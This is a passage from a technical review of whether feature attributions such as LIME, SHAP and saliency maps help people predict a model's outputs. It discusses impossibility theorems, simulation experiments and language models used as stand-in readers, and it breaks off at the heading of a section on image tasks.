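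More importantly, the test compares the scores with people's opinions about which words matter, not with the classifier's behaviour, and a classifier may rely on a word no person would mark. The method also selects words to replace partly because they are expected to matter, as strongly emotional words are, so its scores could match people's opinions for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The gains show that the explanations look more sensible to people, but not that they describe the model better or would help anyone predict it.

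Another approach is to change the model so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues added a second version of every training text, which had most of its words removed but kept the same label. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered their accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same principle to a large language model built by their company, Guide Labs. The model is trained to restore hidden words, so the placeholder for a hidden word is a normal part of its input. They argue that with the usual substitutes for a missing word, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates, not the role of the word. But anyone who has to explain a model already in use would have to replace it to apply this approach.

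## The second view: the attribution answers a different question

Fixing every fault described so far would give scores calculated exactly on realistic inputs, but people could still use them to make wrong predictions. A Shapley value is one feature's share of the gap between the model's output and its average output over the background data. In a counterfactual test, people must predict how the output responds when a feature changes, and that share may not reveal this.

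### A correct score with the wrong sign

The model f(x) = x² − x has one feature. At x = 1 its output is 0. Let the background data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, as they would if 30% of the values were −1, 40% were 0 and 30% were 1. A single feature can join in only one order, so its Shapley value is the output minus the average output:

$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0 - (0.6 - 0) = -0.6$$

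The model's slope is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering x to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. A participant who takes the negative score to mean that raising x lowers the output will predict both changes in the wrong direction.

None of the faults in the first view can be responsible, because the calculation involves no sampling, no straight-line fit, no interaction between features and no impossible combination of values. The score is correct, since the output at x = 1 is 0.6 below average. The average is high because the model returns 2 at x = −1, and that doesn't affect which way the output moves near x = 1.

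### What a Shapley value measures

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe Shapley values as answering the question of why the model returned this output instead of its average output. They add that the average may not correspond to any possible case. In the loan model, the average over the four possible applicants is 0.425, a score no applicant receives.

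In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its slope times its distance from the average, but someone predicting the effect of a change needs the slope alone. Suppose a model adds 2 points for every year of age and the average age is 40. Age then scores −20 for a person of 30, 0 for a person of 40 and +40 for a person of 60, although one more year adds 2 points for each of them. A reader who knows the average age can recover the slope by division, except for the person of 40, whose score would be zero whatever the slope.

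Division no longer works when a model multiplies its features together. Kumar and colleagues show that if the model is a product of d independent features, each with a mean of zero, every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d. With two features and the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Yet raising the first feature by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10, which is 100 times as much.

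With conditional filling, the scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the second feature, the first feature's share of the credit in this example rises from a half to two thirds. The model's outputs on real data stay the same, so what a participant has to predict does not change.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which exact Shapley values are zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant.

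These are not errors by SHAP's own standard. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish methods that attribute a prediction to features from methods that approximate the model in some region and methods that look for a small change that alters the prediction. They warn that using attributions as the coefficients of a local linear model "will not work in general". They also distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to its technical objective from its usefulness for a person's task. LIME is an approximation method, so its weights are at least closer to the kind of information needed to answer a counterfactual question.

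### The impossibility theorem

The examples so far are hand-picked, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same failure is possible at every input if the class of possible models is flexible enough. Their theorem covers any method whose scores are complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. They are linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight path from a reference input to the input being explained, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. LIME does not satisfy these conditions, so the theorem does not apply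 to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a statistical test. A user sees the scores for one input and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour as feature j moves up to a distance δ from its current value. For example, the output may rise with the feature (the null hypothesis) or fall (the alternative). The user's decision rule h converts the scores Φ into a probability of choosing the alternative. Its quality depends on two numbers:

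$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f))$$

Here F⁽⁰⁾ contains the models that fit the null hypothesis and F⁽¹⁾ those that fit the alternative. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the null hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the alternative is true. The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over the whole set, so each number describes the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the scores and picks the alternative with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for every rule based on complete and linear scores,

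$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

No way of reading the scores can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. In a small example, the input is x = 1 and the background is a single reference case at x = 0, so the score is f(1) − f(0). The table gives the outputs of two models, each made of straight lines between the points shown.

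| x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (input explained) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both models return 1 at the input and at the reference case, so the feature scores 0 in both. Between 0.5 and 1.5, A rises and B falls steadily. If the user answers "falls" with probability p when they see a score of 0, the answer is right with probability 1 − p for A and p for B. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p. Knowing the model's output at the input or the reference case does not help, because those outputs are the same for A and B.

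Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction always works. They fix any behaviour near the input, then adjust the slope of a straight line outside that neighbourhood until the average output over the background data produces the score they want. Models that behave identically near the input can therefore have very different scores. For any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, even opposite ones, there is also a pair of models that differ in exactly that respect and have the same scores. This result is stronger than the trivial point that any short summary of a model will fail to distinguish some pair of models.

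Complete and linear methods can fail to detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, however small the changes to the input, because their scores depend on background data far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient (the list of slopes at the input) always detects this sensitivity if the changes are small enough. In the example, the slope at x = 1 is +1 for A and −1 for B, so the slope alone is enough to answer the question.

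Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials that makes the inference the theorem rules out. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who may join the trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That doesn't follow, because Model A has a score of exactly zero even though its slope is 1.

### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must also contain any function that behaves as specified near the input and follows straight lines elsewhere. A class of only linear models fails this condition, but common neural networks meet it because a large enough network of ReLU units (which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged) can reproduce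 any function made of straight pieces.

These conditions exclude some of the cases in the human experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem therefore does not explain poor results on text when the test removes a word. It also does not cover the loan model, which has only yes/no features and whose scores misled the reader because those features interact. The proof covers the independent filling that SHAP's standard software uses. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but did not prove one.

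The user in the theorem also sees the scores for only one input. Participants in a counterfactual test are in much the same position, apart from what they learned in earlier trials. In forward simulation, people first study many inputs with their outputs, and seeing the output for x = 1.5 would be enough to distinguish A from B. But that information would come from the outputs, not the scores, so it would not count towards the simulation gain.

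### Worst cases and average cases

The natural objection is that the theorem covers only the worst case. A rule that works for nearly all models fails the test if it is wrong about even one, and training may rarely produce models like A and B. Someone who expects the output to keep rising once it starts would be right about many real models.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with a result about averages. They explain the prediction at x = 1 for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. These models are far too simple for the main theorem to apply. If the background data have a mean of zero and the average of Xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the score has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter but fewer than half of the models.

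The earlier example, x² − x, is the member of this family with a = 1 and n = 2. For that background, the score and the slope of each member are

$$\phi = 0.4a - 1, \qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1$$

The signs disagree when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time, so the score has the correct sign in 70% of cases. But the slope is negative in 69% of the models, so a participant who always answered "it falls" without looking at a score would do almost as well.

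These formulas also expose a weakness in the reply. The score rises steadily with a, so a reader who knew the family could calculate a, and hence the slope, from the score. For example, a score of −0.6 implies a = 1 and a slope of +1. In this family the scores contain everything needed to answer the question, and the errors come from relying on their sign. The main theorem rules out any such calculation only because it allows every model in a very large class. The average-case result shows that an obvious way of reading SHAP scores often fails, but it doesn't show that the scores contain no information.

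### Experiments on eight datasets

To see what happens with ordinary trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained each network's predictions for 20 test inputs.

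For each numerical feature they examined, they varied its value by up to 10% of its range in either direction, held the other features fixed and recorded the outputs. The recorded outputs gave them the true answers to two questions: whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then answered both questions from the scores, applying a cut-off to the signed score for direction and to its size alone for sensitivity. They plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms for 40 cut-offs. Guessing produces a diagonal line on this plot.

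SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on others. On images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tables were simple enough for the slope at the input to hold across the whole 10% range. They report curves rather than summary numbers, so it is hard to say how large LIME's advantage was.

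The result on direction probably underrates SHAP. In a linear model with a positive slope, the score is positive for values above the average and negative for values below it. If the values are spread evenly around the average, using the sign of the score to predict whether raising the feature raises the output will work only half the time, even for a model that SHAP explains perfectly. A reader who also checked whether the value was high or low could correct for this. Consistent with this account, Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference input had every feature at its minimum rather than its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the score then has the same sign as the slope.

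LIME, on the other hand, had favourable conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues fitted its linear model to 100 random points close to the input and kept the features as plain numbers, which avoids the distortion that the standard software introduces by sorting them into bins. Participants in the human experiments did not see weights from this version. For images, the features were single pixels, whereas people normally see scores for whole patches.

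These experiments used an automatic rule in place of a human reader. People shown SHAP scores have also answered questions about direction with close to chance accuracy, but they could equally have misread the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether an output ever reaches a level ε as a feature moves across a range δ, they sample n random values in that range. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the method never raises a false alarm and detects a real response with probability of at least

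$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that change together, the calculation gives roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Running the model repeatedly is a good approach for an auditor who has access to it. It can't simply replace explanations in a simulation test, because running the model on the edited input would give the participant the answer.

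### Size without direction inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP scores with measured effects inside GPT-2 Small, a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features that are easier to interpret. They then trained two simple classifiers, or probes, one linear and the other a small neural network, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive.

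The researchers used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They measured a feature's real effect by raising its activity and recording how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between scores and effects across 116 features. "Size" compares their magnitudes, and "direction" takes their signs into account.

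| Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, but none of whether raising a feature would make the model more positive or more negative. The linear probe's plain weights gave some indication of the direction of a feature's effect, but none of its size. Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In another check, with ten random draws of 20 features each, no single result remained significant after correction.

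The failure on direction has a simple cause in the linear case. A feature's averaged SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its average in the 2,000 sentences and its average in the 100 background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so that difference is mostly due to chance and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The sign of the weight shows whether the model's output rises or falls when the feature increases, but once the weight is multiplied by that difference, the sign of the result no longer reliably shows this.

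Participants in simulation tests see scores for individual inputs, not averages. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP scores for single sentences, by switching features off. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Both correlations are weak but positive, while those for the averaged scores were clearly negative, at −0.31 and −0.44. Part of the mismatch may also be unrelated to SHAP, because the scores explained the probes, while the effects were measured in GPT-2's output.

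### One input explained, another input tested

The argument about Shapley values applies less to LIME, because LIME's weights are meant to describe how the output changes near the input being explained. But they are meant to apply only near that input, and in forward simulation people predict the output for a different one.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation as a simple model and the region where it is supposed to hold. If that region contains only the explained input, a perfect match gives readers nothing beyond the output they already have, which is the problem with point fidelity. They also point out that SHAP has no clear region, so its readers don't know how far from the input the scores apply.

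They give an example in which a linear explanation must be either inaccurate or extremely narrow. The data lie on three spheres, one inside another, in a space of d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Take any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere that applies within a ball around that point. Either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction

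$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of all the data. With five features, that is one case in 81. With 20, it is fewer than one in a billion, so a new test item would practically never fall inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg designed the example to be difficult, and real data may be much kinder, but it shows why the problem grows so quickly with the number of features.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a reader can infer about the rest of the model from one explanation. They start with all the models that the reader considers possible and that return the observed output. An explanation is informative if the subset of models that also fit it is less complex, meaning less able to match random labels on other inputs. If the explanation is uninformative, the remaining models could still do almost anything on those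 inputs.

Whether an attribution helps predict the model at other inputs depends on what the reader already knows about the model. If the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it everywhere. If it could be any differentiable function, even an exact gradient is uninformative, because the function can change course immediately outside the input. SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth, provided the comparison uses enough inputs, but not about trees of unlimited depth, or even sums of unlimited-depth trees that each use one feature. For such a sum, SHAP measures each feature's contribution at the explained input exactly, relative to the average. But a reader who knows the contribution of an income of €30,000 learns nothing about the contribution of €40,000 if the tree can place a split anywhere between them.

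These results are also worst cases, and trained models are usually smoother than the theory allows. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if the slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly. Alternatively, the explanation could come with a radius within which it stays nearly constant. The explanations in the human experiments came with no such radius, so participants had to guess how far each one applied.

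The guess is harder for text. LIME's surrogate for a film review is a function of the words in that review, so even a perfect surrogate has no weight for a word that appears only in the next one. When the two reviews share a word, the reader has to assume that it has the same effect in both. Records in a table always have the same columns, so the reader can at least apply what they learned about education or age to the next person. This could be one reason LIME seems to have helped with income records but not with reviews, if that difference is real.

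The forest-type results of Bin Rawshan and colleagues fit this view. People did well when they could add up the SHAP scores for the test item, as Shapley values are designed to allow, but not when they had to predict new plots without scores.

A mismatch between score and question can't explain all the disappointing results. In Arora and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews, people got no clear benefit even from the actual coefficients of a linear classifier, although these apply to every review and show directly how the output responds to each word.

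## The third view: people do not extract the information that is there

An explanation can be accurate and relevant to the question without clearly improving people's predictions. The linear classifier's coefficients in the hotel-review experiment are an example. Readers may overlook the information in an explanation, misinterpret it or forget it before they need it.

Low human accuracy alone can't show that people fail to extract information from an explanation, because they also do badly when the information isn't there. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can train a program on what participants saw and test it on the same questions. If the program succeeds where people fail, the information was there and people did not use it. If the program also fails, the information was probably missing.

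### The same questions for people and a program

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues made this comparison with questions about furniture. Each question gave an item's height and length, a model's predicted price and a score for each measurement. The task was to say whether making the item longer would raise the predicted price. Each type of explanation had 20 participants, who answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback. The stand-in reader was a small neural network that received the same numbers and learned from up to 1,000 solved examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals for people.

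| Explanation | Program, 16 examples | Program, 1,000 examples | People, 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5 | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5 | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| None | 55.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |

LIME's scores contained almost all the information needed to answer, but people used only part of it. They scored 21 points higher with LIME than without an explanation (p = .007), about half the 39 points that the program gained with 16 examples.

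Even after 1,000 examples, SHAP raised the program's accuracy by only 4.6 points, which is within the margin of error. More careful reading could not have helped people much, because the scores contained so little information about the question. This result instead supports the second view, that an attribution can be correct and still answer a different question.

Another task in the same paper reversed the ranking of the two methods. Participants had to detect whether someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age before training an income model. They saw plots of the scores for 1,000 people at once. With SHAP, the program was right 100% of the time and people were right 67% of the time. With LIME, the program was right 76% of the time and people 48%. People again extracted less information from the scores than the program did, but which method's scores contained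 the answer depended on the question.

### Why SHAP's scores did not contain the answer

The appendices describe how Chen, Johnson and colleagues made the furniture questions. For each one they drew a new price formula

$$y = 30 \pm \big[(x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - b)^2\big]$$

where x₁ is the height, x₂ the length, and a and b are random numbers between 10 and 15. The sign in front of the bracket was also random. They generated 5,000 items from the formula and trained a separate model on them. Since the formula changed with every question, nobody could succeed by memorising one pricing rule.

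With a plus sign, the price is highest at length b. If the background data are the model's training data, the exact SHAP score for length is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{25}{3} - (x_2 - b)^2$$

where 25/3 is the average squared distance from b in those data. The score depends on how far the length is from b, but not on which side of b it lies, and the side decides the answer.

The sample item in the participants' instructions fits this formula. Its price of $28 is the average price of $30 plus its scores of −8.3 for height and 6.3 for length. Its length was 118, apparently 11.8 in the formula's units. A length score of 6.3 puts the peak about 1.4 units away, at either 10.4 or 13.2. The numbers on the screen fit both positions, but making the item longer raises its price if the peak is at 13.2 and lowers it if the peak is at 10.4.

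LIME had the opposite advantage. Let d be the distance x₂ − b, and let h be the change in length that LIME makes in an altered copy. If the changes are spread evenly around zero, the slope of the fitted line is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(h,\,-(d+h)^2\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = -2d - \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^3]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]} = -2d$$

This is the true slope whatever the width of the neighbourhood, whereas the fitted slope for x³ depended heavily on the width. The two measurements also don't interact in these formulas, so the task avoided both usual reasons why a straight line fits badly. The program's 99.7% shows that LIME can contain the answer, but not how often it does for ordinary models. It also suggests that LIME treated length as a plain number here, because with the standard software's bins, lengths on either side of the peak could get the same score.

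The researchers took the correct answers from the formulas instead of running each trained model on a longer item, and they checked by eye that the models followed the formulas. The models and formulas can't have disagreed often, because LIME's scores came from the trained models and matched the formulas' answers almost every time.

### What held people back with LIME

Participants could answer correctly with LIME if they knew just one rule, that a positive score for length means a longer item costs more. Some of them evidently found it. The standard deviation of accuracy was 28 points with LIME and 13 without an explanation. If eight of the 20 participants had followed the rule perfectly and the other 12 had guessed, the mean would have been 70% and the standard deviation about 26. Chen, Johnson and colleagues also concluded that many participants had learned to use LIME and others had not.

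The instructions may have made the rule harder to find. In a pilot study, the researchers told participants that a positive score means the measurement's value contributes to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price, which is the right rule for LIME but not for SHAP. The researchers removed the passage so that people would learn from feedback instead. The final instructions described a score only as the measurement's contribution to the price, which fits SHAP better than LIME. One more sentence of instruction might have closed much of the gap between people and the program, but the study did not test this.

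How much of the information counts as "unused" also depends on the program chosen for comparison. With LIME, the neural network reached 94.5% after 16 examples. A program based on decision trees scored 48% after 16 examples whichever explanation it received, so it had probably not yet learned to vary its answer. With LIME, it reached 99.6% after 64 examples. People who had seen 15 examples did better than the tree-based program did after 16, but worse than the neural network.

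In the pilot studies, people also struggled when an item had three or more features, and better wording may not fix this. The final study therefore used only two, far fewer than most real models have.

### An unfair comparison on income records

The same paper also trained its program to predict a model of income, and compared the results with Hase and Bansal's. With LIME, the program reached 100% after 100 examples, while people had reached 81.9%. The two tests were different, so the 18-point gap may not show how much information people failed to use.

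The program received LIME's explanation of the test item, including the surrogate's prediction, so it could succeed largely by copying that prediction. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw no explanations of the test items. The human figure also combines results from forward and counterfactual questions.

Without explanations, the program scored 82.3% after 16 examples, while people scored 70.7%. LIME then raised the program's accuracy by 11.9 points and people's by about 11. That removed 67% of the program's remaining errors and 38% of people's. But when the program received LIME's weights without the surrogate's prediction, it removed only 23% of its errors. These figures give no good reason to think that people read LIME badly.

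The experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggests that people can use LIME's scores better than programs can. The researchers trained three kinds of program on the same ten practice cases that participants saw. On income records, people predicted the model better than all three programs when LIME's scores were shown, but worse than two of them without the scores. Ten cases were probably too few for the programs to discover that the scores should be added up, but people worked this out quickly from coloured bars pointing in opposite directions. The researchers had tuned the programs to imitate people, so other settings might have made them more accurate.

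### Remembering what the scores showed

Before that experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted models. Everyone who saw signed scores eventually added them, usually by looking at the longest bars and checking the short ones only in close cases. In the main experiment, once the scores were gone, only 32% to 65% of sessions still fitted this strategy, depending on the dataset. To keep adding scores, people had to recall the direction and strength of each value's effect on earlier predictions. In the other sessions, people fell back on the same strategy as those without explanations, picking a few features that seemed important and trying to recall similar cases.

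To describe this process, the researchers built a model of human memory. It predicts the answer for a new case from remembered cases, each with a weight of

$$S = e^{-\alpha d}\,(\Delta t)^{-1/2}$$

Here d is the difference between the two cases, α is the person's sensitivity to that difference, and Δt is the time since the person saw the old case. A case seen four times as long ago therefore counts half as much, and very faint memories do not count. In simulations, more forgetting led to worse predictions.

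The evidence for this model is mixed. It fitted people's answers more closely than the standard programs did. But on a statistical criterion that penalises adjustable settings, a small neural network did better for people who had seen signed scores. The model's assumed rate of forgetting also came from earlier research, not from these participants.

How much people have to remember depends on the form of the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* found that people predicted less accurately when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it, but did not find the same problem with a list of weights. But that list was the same for every case. LIME and SHAP produce new scores for each prediction, so ten practice cases with five features each give people 50 numbers to remember.

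Forgetting cannot explain all the poor results, because LIME also failed to help in the hotel-review experiment, which left people little time to forget. SHAP scores also may not apply to the next case, even if people remember them perfectly.

### Misreading the display

Some people have trouble with the charts themselves. In the house-price experiment by Jalali and colleagues, one participant could not understand why LIME gave the same range of values for a feature in homes from different price classes. LIME's chart also showed when a value made the predicted class less likely, but not which class it made more likely. SHAP's chart drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so anyone who overlooked the scale could think all the features mattered a great deal.

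Eight SHAP users said the charts confused them very much, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". The same eight scored relatively well on one of the later tasks, so people who find a chart confusing don't necessarily misread it.

Leaving out the signs of the scores causes other mistakes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed some participants how important each feature was, but not which way it pushed the prediction. In 22% to 35% of these sessions, people's answers fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to look for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the features' values. One student in the preliminary study tried to use the importance scores but stopped trusting them because "sometimes it was wrong anyway".

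The main experiment probably understates such problems, because the researchers excluded people who failed a simple comprehension test about the task and display. About a third of those who took the test failed it (165 people), which left 335 in the experiment.

Correct predictions don't prove understanding either. Baer and colleagues asked participants to state the rule behind an AI's decisions, and several who had accurately predicted the decisions named the wrong feature.

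### Comparing an explanation with one's own

People can also see correctly what an explanation highlights and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. They propose that people start by assuming the classifier sees what they see. People then compare the map with the area they would have highlighted themselves for each possible label, and favour the label with the closer match. The theory puts this as

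$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\,\exp\!\big[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\big]$$

P(c | x) is how likely the person thought label c was before seeing the map e. The term s_c, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the map is to people's own drawings for that label, and λ sets how much a mismatch counts.

Suppose someone gives "quill" a 30% chance and "toaster" 70%. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to people's drawings for "quill" and 0.4 to those for "toaster". If λ is 3, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, and its probability becomes 59%. If the map were equally similar to the drawings for both, the probabilities would stay the same, however accurately the map described the classifier.

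Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. Forty-one people saw no maps and 46 saw them. Others drew the areas they considered important for each label. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's label correctly.

| Classifier's label | Without maps | With maps |
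|---|---|---|
| Right (30 images) | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong (59 images) | 33% | 47% |

Without maps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time, which hurt their predictions on images that it got wrong. The maps raised people's accuracy by 8 points on average but lowered it on 33 of the 89 images. Even with a map, people recognised fewer than half of the classifier's mistakes.

Across the images, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how well people did. Much of this correlation came from using what people would answer without a map, but adding the comparison with their drawings significantly improved the predictions (p = .006).

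The maps came from a method that hides random parts of an image and records the classifier's output. It resembles LIME but fits no surrogate, so the 8-point gain isn't an estimate for LIME or SHAP. Yang and colleagues also didn't train a program on the maps, so the maps may not have contained enough information for anyone to predict much better. Their experiment does show how a correct explanation can make people's predictions less accurate. If a classifier picks the right label because of an odd part of the image, a map that correctly highlights that part can lead people to think the classifier chose the other label.

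### Language models as readers

Programs and language models are much cheaper to test than people, and several papers from 2026 use them in place of human readers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had three language models answer questions about short encyclopedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. A version of SHAP adapted to text generation identified the most influential parts of the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each way of presenting these parts added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy, as a range across the three models.

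| Presentation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The top sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The top sentence and its top word, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The top word alone, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| A fluent rewriting by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Rewriting the attributions in fluent prose therefore added little. We might have expected it to help if people mainly struggled with the awkward form of the scores. But the rewriting also removed information. One quoted sentence explained the purpose of an 1804 engine invention and then mentioned an 1805 patent, but the rewritten version kept only the patent.

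The quoted sentences may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the model being predicted. GPT-5-mini's instructions, as Hong and Roth print them, contain the questions and the predicted model's first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gave GPT-5-mini text from which to work out the second answer itself. For one of the predicted models, quoting a random sentence added 4.5 points, while quoting the top-ranked sentence added 16.9. The attribution clearly selected more useful text, but that text may have helped GPT-5-mini answer the question without providing information about how the predicted model works.

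The results also depended heavily on which language model read the explanations. When DeepSeek-R1 read the same explanations of that model, the top sentence added 3.9 points instead of 16.9. When both readers saw the top sentence, they gave the same prediction for only 29% of the questions. Neither reader's result can therefore be assumed to show how much a person would gain from the explanations.

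Hong and Roth also trained a smaller language model to imitate each of the three. It learned from the explanations during training but received only the passage and the question during the test. Training on explanations made from attributions with the templates changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. People who study scores and then make predictions without them are in a similar position, except that they have to hold a few examples in memory. The near-zero gains suggest that these attributions contained little that carried over to a new question, so forgetting may not be the main reason people fail such tests.

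*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used five language models as readers. The explanations were reasons that 18 language models wrote for their own answers, rather than attributions. These explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five readers to the wrong prediction. Using several readers helps to locate the fault, because an error that all of them make probably comes from the explanation, while an error that only one makes probably comes from that reader. Researchers could apply the same check to LIME and SHAP.

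### Where stand-in readers differ from people

Some researchers treat a program's accuracy as an estimate of how useful an explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate program for each type of explanation, adds the highest-scoring features to its input, and compares its accuracy with that of a program given no explanations. The paper justifies this by citing earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues and a positive correlation between such results and people's judgements. But Chen, Johnson and colleagues point out that Pruthi and colleagues' results for people and programs differed significantly.

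A program may also benefit most from explanations that suit its own design. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed attributions from one translation network into another network that was learning to translate. Attributions based on attention, the mechanism such networks use to relate words to one another, were among the most helpful, while a variant of SHAP helped less. The most helpful attributions were also the ones that a similar network could most easily learn to reproduce. There is no reason to expect the same attributions to be the most helpful to people reading a bar chart. Because the attributions came from finished translations, they could reveal part of the answer, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the results only to compare methods with one another.

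Programs that stand in for human readers don't get tired or skip the instructions, and a program trained from scratch has no prior beliefs about furniture prices or incomes. These programs can therefore show that an explanation contains usable information, but not why a person failed to use it. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match human thinking.

A program's success does not even show that the explanation describes the model correctly. If someone reversed the sign of every LIME score in the furniture task, a program trained on the reversed scores would do just as well, because it would learn that a negative score means a higher price. But people who read a positive score as meaning a higher price would get nearly every answer wrong.

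## Whether more faithful explanations go with better human prediction

If LIME and SHAP help people little because they describe models badly, methods that score higher on faithfulness should help people predict models better. The other two views don't imply this, because a faithful attribution can still answer the wrong question or confuse its readers.

Researchers have scored several explanation methods for faithfulness and measured how well people predict the model with each. The relationship between faithfulness and prediction is weak or absent on images and moderate on text, but people in the text test could get much of the answer directly from the explanation.

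### Six methods on three image tasks

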